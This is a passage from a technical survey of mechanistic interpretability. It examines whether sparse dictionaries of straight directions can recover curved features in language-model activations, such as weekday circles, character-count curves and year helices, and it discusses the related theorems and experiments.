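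Garg and colleagues' results suggest how much this last difference could matter. With 128 active features, *K*² is 16,384, so linear readouts that work for every input would probably need more than the 4,096 dimensions of the larger model that Peng and colleagues studied. But most inputs are easier than the worst case. If the feature directions are random and each active feature has a value of 1, the interference in a readout is typically about √(128/4,096), or 0.18. An ordinary encoder might therefore do well on most inputs but badly on unlucky combinations of features.

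The assumptions about the data are harder to defend. Two features that always occur together cannot be separated, even in principle. The richness assumption requires every combination of *K* features to occur somewhere among the possible inputs, and 131,072 features form about 8.6 billion pairs. Some pairs cannot occur together because of what they mean, such as "entirely in French" and "entirely in Japanese". Hierarchies also violate this requirement, so recovering general and specific features needed a separate theorem.

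The postulate is an assumption, and Peng and colleagues state that their uniqueness theorem does not prove that atomic features exist. They suggest that a reader might take so strong a conclusion as evidence against the premise. A dictionary-learning procedure will return atoms for any data, including activations that were not generated by sparse sums of directions. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) therefore studies the properties of the best dictionary for any data. If some features are curves or surfaces, for instance, the theorems do not establish what the atoms that cover them mean.

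### New features and old dictionaries

If the hypothesis holds, a feature acquired in training adds a column to *A*. A dictionary from before that training lacks the column, but the omission is easy to overlook because a typical dictionary has more atoms than the space has dimensions. The atoms usually span the whole space, so a reconstruction that used enough of them, with coefficients of either sign, could match any activation exactly. The only sign of the new feature is a worse reconstruction when few atoms can be active.

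Suppose the network with the three atoms at 120° acquires a new feature along (0, 1). An input that contains only this feature produces the activation (0, 1). The encoder selects the second atom with a value of 0.87, and the reconstruction is (−0.43, 0.75). The squared error is 0.25, a quarter of the activation's squared length. Someone who looked only at the list of active atoms would see that the second atom was strongly active and could easily mistake the new feature for the one that atom already represents.

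Training a new dictionary after the change does not guarantee that the feature will appear in it. Leaving out a feature that has a value of at most 1 and occurs in one input out of 10,000 adds no more than 0.0001 to the average squared error, so a dictionary without it can fit almost as well. By the recovery principle, whether a feature is included depends on how common it is compared with everything else that doesn't fit, not on how important it is to the network's behaviour. Researchers can make a rare feature common by choosing texts that contain it, but they first have to suspect what it is.

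## The view that features are curved shapes, not directions

If a feature's values lie along a curve, a dictionary of straight directions may fail to show it clearly, even if the feature is common. Small networks that learned modular addition represent numbers as points on circles. Researchers have also found circles, helices and other shapes in large models trained on ordinary text and images, but they disagree about how much of each shape a model uses.

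### Sums of points on surfaces

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* extends the linear representation hypothesis to curved features. Each feature *i* has a shape, which is a smooth curve or surface in activation space, and each value θ of the feature corresponds to a point *p*ᵢ(θ) on that shape. An activation is the sum of one point for each feature present in the input:

*h* = Σ *p*ᵢ(θᵢ), where only a few features *i* are present at once.

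The linear representation hypothesis is the special case of the model in which every shape is a straight ray. A ray in the direction *a*ᵢ has points *p*ᵢ(θ) = θ*a*ᵢ, so the sum becomes Σ θᵢ*a*ᵢ.

Suppose a layer with three neurons stores the day of the week on a circle in its first two coordinates and the temperature along its third. If Monday is at (1, 0), Tuesday is a seventh of the way around the circle, at (0.62, 0.78). A Tuesday with a temperature value of 2 produces the activation (0.62, 0.78, 2). If the day feature could take any value on the circle, the activations for all days and temperatures would cover a cylinder.

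Each shape lies in a flat subspace, which has two dimensions for a circle and one for a ray. Superposition occurs when these subspaces have more dimensions in total than the layer. The paper offers this as a precise setting for studying dictionaries, without claiming that real networks satisfy it.

### Circles for days and months

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, define when a feature with several dimensions splits into simpler ones. The definition is their answer to anyone who defends directions by saying that a circle is just two features, a cosine and a sine. They call a feature reducible if some rotation of its coordinates separates it into parts that are statistically independent, or into parts that are never active together. A place's latitude and longitude might be an example of the first case, and dog breeds,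 each with its own direction, an example of the second.

A circle is not reducible in either way. When the cosine is 1, the sine must be 0, and when the cosine is 0, the sine must be 1 or −1, so the two coordinates are not independent. Rotation doesn't make them independent, because a circle looks the same from every angle.

Real features meet these definitions only to some degree, so Engels and colleagues turned the definitions into scores. They grouped the atoms of sparse autoencoders by direction and examined the activations each group could reconstruct. In GPT-2, an early language model, they found circles for days, months and the years of the twentieth century, all ranked in the top 28 of 1,000 groups. They found few other interpretable groups and could not tell whether such features are rare or their method misses them.

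To test whether models use the circles, the researchers asked them questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" Llama 3 8B got 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions right, and Mistral 7B got 31 and 125. GPT-2 got only 8 and 10 right, although it has the circles too.

They then found the plane of the circle in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and moved activations within it from one day's position to another's. They replaced everything outside the plane with its average over all the questions, so that no other copy of the original day could influence the answer. In the early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole activation. When they tried positions across the plane in Mistral 7B, including points well inside and outside the circle, the answer depended mainly on the angle.

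This is strong evidence that the two dimensions work together, but it does not show how the models calculate the answer. Sheridan Feucht and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama reasons about cyclic concepts and concluded that it uses ordinary base-10 addition. A model can therefore arrange the months in a circle without moving around that circle to do arithmetic.

### Seven points or a ring

The seven days of the week give only seven points on the circle, so researchers interpolate the arcs between them. Engels and colleagues found some evidence that these arcs are meaningful. In Mistral 7B, "very early" on a given day lay slightly towards the previous day and "very late" slightly towards the next, as if the circle represented continuous time.

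Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduce this shift in Llama-3.1-8B but doubt the interpretation. Stating a clock time moved the activation by at most 6.3° around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving activations halfway to a neighbouring day changed the model's predicted hour for an event by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. Moving them the same distance along a direction outside the circle's plane made the prediction up to 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. Llama represents the time of day along a direction almost at right angles to the weekday circle.

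The arcs do not represent uncertainty between days either. Gupta and colleagues wrote prompts that ranged from certain ("always" on one day and "never" on another) to uncertain ("sometimes" on both). As the prompts became less certain, the activations moved along the line from one of the two days towards the centre, ending 21% to 27% closer to it when the prompt favoured neither day. Averaging all the activations would have hidden this, because the average of a Monday cluster and a Tuesday cluster lies between them.

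Gupta and colleagues also moved activations steadily around the circle of weekdays at layer 2, near the model's input. The output changed little near each day and rapidly in between. It changed more smoothly when they made the same movement at layer 28, near the output. Smooth steering in a late layer is therefore weak evidence of a continuous feature, since little computation remains that could turn a gradual change into an abrupt one. Part of the step-like pattern came from the output probabilities of the weekday names themselves, but a weaker version remained without them. Weekdays are also unusually likely to show separate states, and Gupta and colleagues suggest testing a continuous concept such as colour.

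In Gupta and colleagues' test on web text, activations for the same weekday were scattered widely, with a typical spread of 0.65 times the circle's radius, compared with a distance of 0.90 between neighbouring days. Most of the scatter came from the preceding text, which shifted all seven days together. When they removed this shift, the spread fell to 0.23 and seven separate clusters appeared. Without that correction, someone measuring angles from a fixed centre could have confused a change in the preceding text with a different day.

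### Counting characters on a curve

The most detailed account of a model using a curved feature concerns line breaks. Much of the text that language models are trained on has a maximum line width, so a model has to predict when the next word will not fit on the line. Its input is tokens rather than characters, and it has no image of the page. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

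Gurnee and colleagues averaged a model's activations for each count of characters so far on the line, from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and capturing 95% of their variation took six dimensions. A linear readout of an early layer still explained 98.5% of the variance in the count. One direction can be enough to read the count even when the curve extends through several dimensions, just as you can tell how far someone has climbed a spiral staircase from their height, although the staircase also turns.

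The model needs the extra dimensions because attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, compare vectors by projection. In a simple case, a character count of *i* lies on a circle at angle φ*i*, and a line width of *k* lies at angle φ*k*. The projection of one onto the other is cos φ(*k* − *i*), which is highest when the line is already full. If a head first rotates the count by φε, the result is cos φ(*k* − *i* − ε), which is highest ε characters before the end of the line. The same rotation works for every line width. If the model stored both numbers along one direction, the comparison would give their product, which grows steadily with *i* instead of peaking near the end of the line.

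The heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku do something similar with the six-dimensional curve. In the residual stream, the vectors for the count and the line width overlap by at most about 0.25. One head transforms them so that the overlap is close to 1 when the count is slightly below the line width. That head alone cannot distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but other heads rotate the curve by different amounts, and their combined output separates all the relevant distances.

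In the last step, which is linear, the model represents the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word along perpendicular directions near the output, so a straight boundary separates words that fit from words that don't. The model uses the curve to compute a comparison that a linear readout can recover, much as hidden units make exclusive-or linearly separable.

Interventions support this account. Deleting the subspace that contains the counting curve greatly increased the model's prediction error only where the next token was a line break. In one example, the line had 42 of its 50 characters and the next word was "aluminum". Replacing the average activation for that count with the average for another count, only within the subspace's six dimensions, changed whether the model broke the line.

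Gurnee and colleagues began by training readouts for quantities they expected the model to track, but made little progress because the model did not represent those quantities cleanly. They then used a dictionary and found families of features that were active over different ranges of the count, which first suggested a curve. They could draw the curve only because they could label each activation with its exact count. This labeling would be much harder for a concept without a known numerical scale.

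### Colours, temperatures and years

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* examined several concepts in one 4,096-dimensional layer of Llama-3.1-8B to see how common such shapes are. For each concept, it collected activations for many values, mostly by putting each value into the same sentence.

| Concept | Shape |
|---|---|
| Colour | Paraboloid (a bowl), with hue running around it |
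| Year | Helix |
| Day of the week | Circle |
| Geographical location | Branching tree |
| Temperature, age, formality, sentence length | Line |

Four of the eight concepts in the table form lines. If those lines are nearly straight, one direction is enough to represent each concept, so the survey supports a mixture of straight and curved features better than a general rule that features are curved.

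The researchers also steered the model along some of the shapes. For temperature, they moved the activation in small steps from the average for one range of temperatures to the average for the next, and recorded the probabilities of words such as "freezing", "chilly", "warm" and "burning". The probabilities changed smoothly and in the expected order. Steering along days, colours and other concepts also produced smooth changes. These results show that the shapes affect the output. But the researchers intervened in layer 19 of 32, on the last token of the sentence, and Gupta and colleagues' results suggest that the response might be less smooth in an earlier layer.

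### Regions between archetypes

DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on images without labels, may have a different kind of feature. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) began *Into the Rabbit Hull* by fitting a dictionary of 32,000 directions to it. The result differed from what the linear representation hypothesis would suggest. Many of the directions were similar to each other, some formed opposite pairs such as "white" and "black", and three that encoded position in the image were active almost everywhere.

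Fel and colleagues propose that the model represents each patch of an image by its position among reference points called archetypes, which belong to groups such as animals, colours and textures. A patch showing a rabbit might be close to "rabbit" among the animals, "brown" among the colours and "fluffy" among the textures. The patch's activation is the sum of weighted averages of archetypes, one from each of a few groups, with non-negative weights that add up to 1 within each group. The possible averages of three archetypes fill a triangle, so a feature on this account is a point or a bounded region. A direction has no endpoint, but on this account steering an activation towards "rabbit" should stop helping once the activation reaches that archetype.

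Their main theoretical argument is based on how attention works. An attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors, one for each patch, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. The transformer then transforms its heads' outputs and adds them, which produces the sum of averages that the proposal requires. However, the vectors that a head averages come from the image it is processing, so the argument doesn't establish that different images share archetypes. Without shared archetypes, there would be no stable features to find.

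The experimental evidence, which Fel and colleagues call preliminary, has a similar weakness. Ten archetypes rebuilt the patches of an image more accurately than the 32,000-atom dictionary did, but Fel and colleagues chose the archetypes separately for each image and used the same dictionary for all images. Many other theories would also allow the activations of a single image to occupy a small region.

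Even if the proposal is correct, the activations of one layer may not determine the groups. Fel and colleagues prove that the same overall region can usually arise from different sets of smaller regions. For example, adding every point in a triangle to every point in the same triangle turned upside down can produce a regular hexagon, but so can adding points from three line segments. An observer who saw only the hexagon could not tell whether the network had two features with three archetypes each or three features with two each. Fel and colleagues suggest using attention weights and earlier layers to decide.

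### Why text produces circles

Alexander Modell and colleagues (2025) relate the shape of a feature to the structure of the concept it represents. Months repeat in a cycle, so placing them on a circle preserves which months are close together. This relation does not explain how a model that only predicts text would acquire the shape. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives the shape from how often words occur near one another.

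Their proof concerns word embeddings. Suppose words *i* and *j* occur close together with probability *P*ᵢⱼ, and individually with probabilities *P*ᵢ and *P*ⱼ. Training depends on a table *M* whose entries are approximately log(*P*ᵢⱼ/(*P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ)), so an entry is positive when two words occur together more often than by chance. Each coordinate of the trained word vectors, taken across all words, is an eigenvector of this table scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue.

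In English text, the entry for two months depends mainly on the interval *s* between them, so it can be written as *C*(*s*), with *C*(*s*) = *C*(−*s*). To find the eigenvectors, multiply the table by a wave cos ω*j*, where ω = 2π*k*/12 and *k* is a whole number. The result for month *i* is

Σ *C*(*s*) cos ω(*i* + *s*) = cos ω*i* × Σ *C*(*s*) cos ω*s*.

The sine terms for *s* and −*s* cancel, so they don't appear. Multiplying the wave by the table gives the same wave times a constant, λₖ, so the wave is an eigenvector with eigenvalue λₖ. The wave sin ω*i* has the same eigenvalue. The two waves give month *i* the coordinates (cos ω*i*, sin ω*i*) times a common factor, which places the months on a circle.

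If the association is 1 between a month and itself and halves with each additional month of separation, the eigenvalues for waves that complete one, two and three cycles a year are 1.98, 0.98 and 0.61. The two largest coordinates trace a circle that runs through the year once, and the faster waves add smaller ripples in other dimensions. Historical years do not repeat, so similar waves produce an open, rippled curve. A weighted sum of these waves can also approximate a straight ramp, which explains why a linear readout can recover a year or a character count from a curve.

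The predicted shapes match those in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in large language models, although the proof does not apply to large language models. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the mathematics to other symmetries and derives a sphere that matches how language models represent objects in the night sky.

The circle of months doesn't depend on text that mentions two months together. Karkada and colleagues deleted all the month-to-month entries from a co-occurrence table for 25,000 words, and the resulting embeddings still placed the months in order around a circle. (They left out "May", which is also a common verb.) Words such as "ski" and "beach" supply the missing information because they occur more often near some months than others. A few strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order, but the number words "one" to "seventeen"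 were not.

These results are good evidence that learning produces curved features that nobody built in. They also weaken the case for inferring a computation from a shape, because months form a circle even in a word embedding, which does no calendar arithmetic.

### Dimension, curvature and the space itself

Discussions of curved features often combine three claims that need different evidence: that a feature needs several dimensions, that its values lie on a curve, and that the activation space is non-Euclidean. The points (*t*, *t*²) lie on a curve, but the first coordinate alone recovers *t*. A triangle of archetypes needs two dimensions but contains no curve. A circle is curved and needs two dimensions, so it is a counterexample to the claim that all features are one-dimensional, but it still lies in a flat, Euclidean plane. Engels and colleagues accept that their circles are linear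 in the sense that they occupy a flat subspace.

Distances along the surface of a sphere do not obey Euclidean geometry, and the angles of a triangle drawn on it add up to more than 180°. But the sphere fits in ordinary three-dimensional space. Finding a spherical feature in a network therefore shows that distances along a feature can differ from distances in the surrounding space, not that the surrounding space is curved.

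A linear readout can also fail when the features aren't curved. In 2024, Róbert Csordás and colleagues reported that small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, stored the items in the sequence by magnitude instead of direction. As a simplified example, suppose two items *a* and *b* are each 1 or −1, and the network stores *h* = *a* + *b*/2.

| *a* | *b* | *h* |
|---|---|---|
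| 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| −1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| −1 | −1 | −1.5 |

The sign of *h* gives *a*. No single threshold on *h* gives *b*, because *b* alternates down the column. To read *b*, an observer has to find *a*, subtract it, and take the sign of what remains. Shi and colleagues classify readouts by the operations they allow, and this one needs more than a weighted sum followed by a threshold. Looking for curves would not help, because both items lie along the same straight direction.

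A curved feature can also be new because the values along it have changed order. Suppose a network places the seven days of the week on a circle in an arbitrary order, with Monday next to Thursday, and further training rearranges them in calendar order. The days still occupy the same seven points, so if they are equally common, the plane, the average activation and the variance all stay the same. A dictionary fitted before the change would reconstruct the new activations just as well as the old ones. An observer could find the new order only by comparing the positions of known days.

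### Trees and hyperbolic space

The best argument for non-Euclidean features concerns hierarchies. The number of nodes in a tree can grow exponentially with distance from the root, while the volume of a ball in *d*-dimensional Euclidean space grows only as the *d*-th power of its radius. Euclidean space should therefore eventually have too little room for the tree's nodes.

The simplest tree for testing this is a hub with *n* leaves. Each leaf is one step from the hub and two steps from every other leaf. Suppose we place these nodes in *d* dimensions with distortion *D*, meaning that, after rescaling, every distance is at least the number of steps and at most *D* times that number. Every leaf is then within *D* of the hub, and any two leaves are at least 2 apart. Balls of radius 1 around the leaves therefore do not overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius *D* + 1 around the hub.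 Comparing volumes gives *n* ≤ (*D* + 1)^*d*, or

*D* ≥ *n*^(1/*d*) − 1.

For 10,000 leaves, the bound falls quickly as the dimension rises.

| Dimensions | Lower bound on distortion |
|---|---|
| 2 | 99 |
| 6 | 3.6 |
| 13 | 1.03 |
| 4,096 | 0.002 |

In a plane, some distances must therefore be wrong by a factor of at least 99 relative to others. Distortion is never below 1, so the bound is uninformative from 14 dimensions upwards. The objection still applies if a network confines a hierarchy to a small subspace, such as the six dimensions of the character count, but not if the hierarchy can use the whole of a large layer.

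If we place 10,000 leaves in a flat space of 4,096 dimensions, each at distance 1 from the hub in a random direction, then with more than 99% probability no two directions overlap by more than 0.1. Any two leaves are then at least √1.8, or about 1.34, apart. The correct distance is 2, so the distortion is below 1.5. Euclidean space cannot do much better in any number of dimensions, because the distortion for a hub with many leaves is at least about √2.

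Deeper trees are harder, but a flat space can still represent them. One way is to make each edge a unit vector perpendicular to all the others and place each node at the sum of the edges on its path from the root. Two nodes then differ by one unit along each edge on the path between them, so by Pythagoras their squared distance equals the number of steps between them. Nodes 16 steps apart are only 4 units apart, but squaring the distances recovers the tree exactly. So the tree that Llama-3.1-8B forms for geographical locations is not evidence that its activation space is non-Euclidean.

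A tree needs fewer dimensions in hyperbolic space, a curved space where a circle's circumference grows exponentially with its radius, than in flat space. In a hyperbolic plane of standard curvature, a circle of radius 89 around the hub can hold all 10,000 leaves with a distortion of only 1.1. But the coordinates need more precision. On the usual map, which fits the hyperbolic plane inside a disc of radius 1, these leaves lie about 4.5 × 10⁻³⁹ from the edge. Recording that gap takes about 127 binary digits, far more than the 16 or 32 that networks typically use for a number.

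Methods that build in hyperbolic geometry have shown gains when dimensions are scarce. In 2017, Maximilian Nickel and Douwe Kiela embedded the noun hierarchy of WordNet, a large lexical database, and five hyperbolic dimensions reproduced it far better than 200 Euclidean ones. In 2025, Neil He and colleagues trained language models with about a billion parameters that use hyperbolic operations throughout. They reported improvements of up to 4% over comparable Euclidean models on tests of knowledge and reasoning. Those models have hyperbolic features because their designers put them in a hyperbolic space. An ordinary transformer combines its activations by weighted sums and compares them by projection, so it has to use any curved feature through these flat-space operations.

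## Whether straight directions can recover curved features

The curved features of an ordinary transformer lie in a flat space, so enough straight directions can always reconstruct them. But as the example of a single circle shows, a dictionary that reconstructs a curve perfectly may give an observer no sign that the curve exists.

### Rebuilding a circle

Suppose the seven days of the week are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0). A dictionary of four atoms that point along the axes can rebuild every point on the circle exactly, with at most two atoms active. Each axis needs two atoms, one for each sign, because a standard sparse autoencoder allows only non-negative values. The point at angle θ has the value |cos θ| on one horizontal atom and |sin θ| on one vertical atom.

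| Atom | Days that activate it, with their values |
|---|---|
| (1, 0) | Sunday 0.62, Monday 1, Tuesday 0.62 |
| (0, 1) | Tuesday 0.78, Wednesday 0.97, Thursday 0.43 |
| (−1, 0) | Wednesday 0.22, Thursday 0.90, Friday 0.90, Saturday 0.22 |
| (0, −1) | Friday 0.43, Saturday 0.97, Sunday 0.78 |

Someone labelling these atoms would find four overlapping stretches of the week but no atom for the whole week. The perfect reconstruction doesn't show that the days form a single curved feature, because the same atoms can reconstruct every point in the plane. The error would also be zero if the days filled a disc or if the two coordinates belonged to unrelated features.

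Now suppose the dictionary has *n* evenly spaced atoms, of which only one can be active. A point at an angle δ from the nearest atom activates it with value cos δ, which leaves an error of sin δ. The error is largest halfway between two atoms, where it is sin(π/*n*), or 0.43 for seven atoms and 0.13 for 24. The fit is much better on average. For points spread evenly around the circle, seven atoms explain 94% of the variance and 24 atoms explain 99.4%.

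Seven atoms placed exactly on the seven days would reconstruct all of them without error, and each atom would have a clear label. But the labels would be the same whether the days formed a ring or pointed in unrelated directions, so finding the ring would require comparing the atoms' directions. Missing the ring may matter little for weekdays, since Gupta and colleagues found that Llama treats them largely as separate states. It matters more for a feature such as a character count, where the order of the values is essential.

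### A definition of capture

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Usha Bhalla, Thomas Fel and colleagues define what it means for a dictionary to capture a shape that lies in a flat subspace of *k* dimensions. The dictionary captures the shape at precision ε if one fixed group of at most *k* atoms rebuilds every point on the shape to within ε, using the values the autoencoder actually gives those atoms.

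By this definition, the four atoms above do not capture the circle, which needs only two dimensions. Two atoms with non-negative values can reach only the wedge between them. A constant offset of (−1, −1) would let two atoms cover the whole circle, because their values, 1 + cos θ and 1 + sin θ, are never negative. But an autoencoder uses the same offset for all inputs, so both atoms would also have to be active on every input unrelated to weekdays to cancel the offset.

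The paper's main theorem gives conditions under which capture is possible. Let μ be the largest absolute overlap between any two dictionary atoms. Suppose some *k* atoms span exactly the subspace of the shape, μ < 1/(2*k* − 1), and the autoencoder rebuilds the shape to within λ. Then an idealized decoder with the same atoms captures the shape with an error of at most a constant times λ. The limit on μ is 1/3 for a circle and 1/11 for a curve in six dimensions, such as the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

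The idealized decoder picks atoms one at a time, always taking the one whose projection onto the unexplained remainder is largest in absolute value. Suppose a point is a weighted sum of the *k* right atoms, and the largest weight has absolute value *w*. The atom with that weight has a projection of at least *w* − (*k* − 1)μ*w* in absolute value, because each of the other right atoms can cancel at most μ*w*. A wrong atom has a projection of at most *k*μ*w*. The decoder therefore picks a right atom whenever 1 − (*k* − 1)μ > *k*μ, which rearranges to the condition in the theorem.

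Neither way of rebuilding the circle meets this condition, because opposite atoms overlap by −1 and neighbours among seven evenly spaced atoms overlap by 0.62. The theorem therefore applies only to dictionaries without such solutions, and gives no reason to expect that training will avoid them. A real autoencoder also selects all its active atoms in one step, and Bhalla and colleagues acknowledge this gap between the theorem and practice.

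When a dictionary has more atoms for a shape than the shape has dimensions, different atoms can cover different regions of the shape. Bhalla and colleagues call this tiling and distinguish two forms. In shattering, the regions barely overlap, so the active atom changes as the feature's value changes, as with the seven atoms for the seven days. In dilution, several atoms are active at every point, their combination changes gradually along the shape, and the group contains many more than *k* atoms. Dilution is harder to interpret because most of the atoms are redundant and none is active alone in any region.

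### Known shapes in 128 dimensions

To see which regime training produces, Bhalla and colleagues generated activations from 48 known shapes: six versions each of circles, spheres, tori (doughnut surfaces), Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat discs and line segments. They placed each shape in a random subspace of a 128-dimensional space and made each activation by adding one point from each of four shapes. They rescaled the shapes to the same typical size so that large shapes would not dominate the error. They then trained dictionaries of 512 atoms on two million activations, varying the limit on active atoms from 3 to 25.

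For each shape, they selected as many atoms as the shape has dimensions and measured how much of its variation those atoms alone could reconstruct. This score was highest when the dictionaries were limited to about four active atoms. Lower limits split the shapes across unrelated groups of atoms, and higher limits spread them thinly over too many.

The peak is a little puzzling, because a dictionary limited to four active atoms must have missed part of most activations. The shapes have 2.6 dimensions on average, so capturing all four in an activation would typically take about ten active atoms. The test is also easier than it looks, because the 48 shapes together need only 126 of the 128 available dimensions and the data therefore do not involve superposition. This makes failure to capture the shapes stronger evidence than success would have been.

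### Curved features in Llama-3.1-8B

Bhalla and colleagues then trained five types of autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, where they had found circles, lines and a helix. The types were TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, the standard design with a sparsity penalty, and Matryoshka, which nests smaller dictionaries inside a larger one. The dictionaries had 32,768 or 65,536 atoms, and training used 500 million tokens. The main analysis included only autoencoders that explained more than 85% of the variance, so poor reconstruction cannot account for the results.

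None of this produced compact capture. As the researchers added atoms to the group for a shape, the explained variance kept rising well after the atoms outnumbered the shape's dimensions and then levelled off, which is the pattern of dilution. This result is an average over shapes and designs, so a few dictionaries may have captured a few shapes compactly.

Years are the clearest example. In most of the dictionaries, some atoms became active every ten years, in response to the last digit, while others carried information about the decade. An observer could label both kinds correctly without seeing that the years lie along a helix. For days of the week, different atoms dominated different regions of the space around the circle. The boundaries between these regions depended on the type of autoencoder, so their shape partly reflects the method.

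Bhalla and colleagues suggest that tiling also explains some known problems with sparse autoencoders. For example, changing one atom often steers a model badly. This would be expected if the atom covers a patch of a curve, because moving the activation along the atom's direction takes it off the curve.

### Grouping atoms by co-activation

If a dictionary spreads a shape over many atoms, an observer might recover the shape by finding which atoms belong together. The researchers who found the weekday circles grouped atoms that point in similar directions. This method can fail even in the best case, because two atoms that capture a circle may be at right angles. It can also fail for tiling, where atoms on opposite sides of the circle point in opposite directions.

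Bhalla and colleagues looked instead at which atoms are active together, using a model that physicists developed for magnets. They set *s*ᵢ to 1 if atom *i* is active and −1 if it is not. The Ising model gives each pattern of active atoms a probability proportional to

exp(Σ *J*ᵢⱼ*s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ + Σ *h*ᵢ*s*ᵢ),

where the first sum runs over pairs. The number *h*ᵢ accounts for how common atom *i* is. The coupling *J*ᵢⱼ is positive if the two atoms tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other, given the state of all the other atoms.

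The last condition is the reason for using this model instead of counting how often atoms are active together. If atoms for "invoice" and "meeting" are both often active with an atom for business text but are otherwise unrelated, they will be active together more often than by chance. Their coupling will still be zero, because the business-text atom explains the pattern.

The signs of the couplings also distinguish the three regimes. Atoms that capture a shape form a small group with mostly positive couplings. A shattered shape gives a large group with mostly negative couplings, because only one atom is active at a time, and a diluted shape gives a large group with both. An algorithm therefore searches for sets of atoms with strong couplings of either sign, and a further check tests whether the group's values vary mainly in a few dimensions.

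Of the five similarity measures compared, the Ising model's couplings and the simpler conditional probability of co-activation separated known groups best. Similarity of direction did not separate them. The comparison used only three atoms each for colours, days and temperature, so it is weak support for the Ising model over conditional probability.

Bhalla and colleagues then applied the full procedure to a BatchTopK dictionary of Llama without specifying which concepts to look for. It recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found a previously undescribed surface that encodes uncertainty in scientific text, such as the degree of measurement error or imprecision. This is close to what the search for new features requires, because the surface was not on any list of concepts. However, the paper's steering tests cover only familiar concepts such as temperature and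 years, so the uncertainty surface is a good hypothesis about what Llama uses rather than an established feature.

Faults in the underlying dictionary carry over to the method. An atom that responds to parts of several shapes makes the couplings less clear, and diluted shapes do not form clean groups. Bhalla and colleagues call this kind of analysis "a workaround, not a solution". They also leave open whether real activations lie on manifolds in the strict mathematical sense.

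### Atoms spent on a common curve

Tiling could also stop a dictionary from finding other features. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained autoencoders with 4, 8 and 24 atoms on points from a circle. Four atoms are enough for perfect reconstruction, but the training loss kept falling slightly with more atoms.

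This happens because the sparsity penalty is proportional to the sum of the values. If the two nearest atoms rebuild each point exactly, that sum averages 1.27 with four atoms, 1.05 with eight and 1.01 with 24. Extra atoms therefore lower the training loss even when they don't improve the reconstruction.

Michaud and colleagues turned this into a model of how a dictionary divides its atoms among features, in which each atom goes wherever it lowers the total loss most. They assumed that the *i*-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to *i*^−(1+α), and that *n* atoms reduce the loss on a curved feature to *n*^−β. If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to the dictionary size *N*. If β is smaller, it grows only as *N*^((1+β)/(1+α)), so a growing share of atoms goes to refining curves that the dictionary already covers.

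A single curved feature can take up most of a dictionary's atoms. In a simulation in which only the most common feature was curved and α was 0.5, a dictionary of 100 million atoms represented just 3 million features when β was far below α. This can happen because the *n*-th atom on the curve lowers the loss by about β*n*^−(1+β), while the first atom on feature *i* lowers it by *i*^−1.5, in the same units. For example, with β = 0.05 and *n* close to 100 million, the two gains are equal when *i* is about 3 million, so rarer features get no atom. Michaud and colleagues measured a β of roughly 0.05 on hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions.

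Their own strongest counterevidence comes from shapes whose points vary in distance from the centre, as they would if a feature varied in strength. On these shapes, the loss stopped improving at about 2*d* atoms for a *d*-dimensional feature. A circle therefore needs about four atoms, probably one pair along each axis. Earlier work had found such variation in circular features in real language models, so the damaging case may be uncommon.

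The evidence from dictionaries for real networks is inconclusive. If thousands of atoms tiled one curve, many would have a neighbour pointing in almost the same direction. Very few atoms had such a neighbour in dictionaries for the language model Gemma 2 2B, and in the one dictionary that Michaud and colleagues checked closely, all of those neighbours were dead. Near-duplicates were more common in a dictionary for the image classifier InceptionV1, but these may be copies, which the training loss does little to discourage. The dilution in Llama shows that curved features take more atoms than they need, but it does not show that they crowd out many other features.

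### The residual and its floor

Larger dictionaries reconstruct activations more accurately, but with diminishing returns. Leo Gao and colleagues found in 2024 that a power law plus a constant, *c* + *aN*^−*b*, fits the reconstruction error best. Here *N* is the number of atoms in the dictionary, and *c* is the error that would remain no matter how many atoms were added.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, investigated the cause of this floor in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. For each dictionary, they fitted the best linear map from the activation to the residual, which is the difference between the activation and its reconstruction. These maps explained between 15% and 72% of the residual's variance. The part they predict shrinks as dictionaries grow, as expected if it consists largely of straight features that small dictionaries have no room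 for. At a fixed number of active atoms, the unpredictable, nonlinear part stayed roughly constant in middle layers as dictionaries grew, and fell somewhat in other layers.

The nonlinear part seems to contain fewer straight features that a larger dictionary could learn. Engels and colleagues trained a new autoencoder on each part. The one trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its atoms were about five percentage points less interpretable. Both differences are small. Adding the nonlinear part back to the reconstruction still improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size, so it isn't harmless noise.

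Straight atoms can fit curved features, so curvature alone does not explain the floor. Four atoms can rebuild a circle with no error, and in general 2*d* atoms can rebuild any shape in *d* dimensions if up to *d* of them can be active. Even with only one active atom, the worst error on a circle is sin(π/*n*) for *n* atoms, which falls towards zero as *n* grows.

Tiling can still make the loss fall so slowly that it seems to have reached a floor. With β = 0.05, using 64 times as many atoms on a feature lowers its loss by only 19%. A fitted floor is extrapolated from dictionaries of limited size, and over that range a slow decline can be hard to distinguish from a constant.

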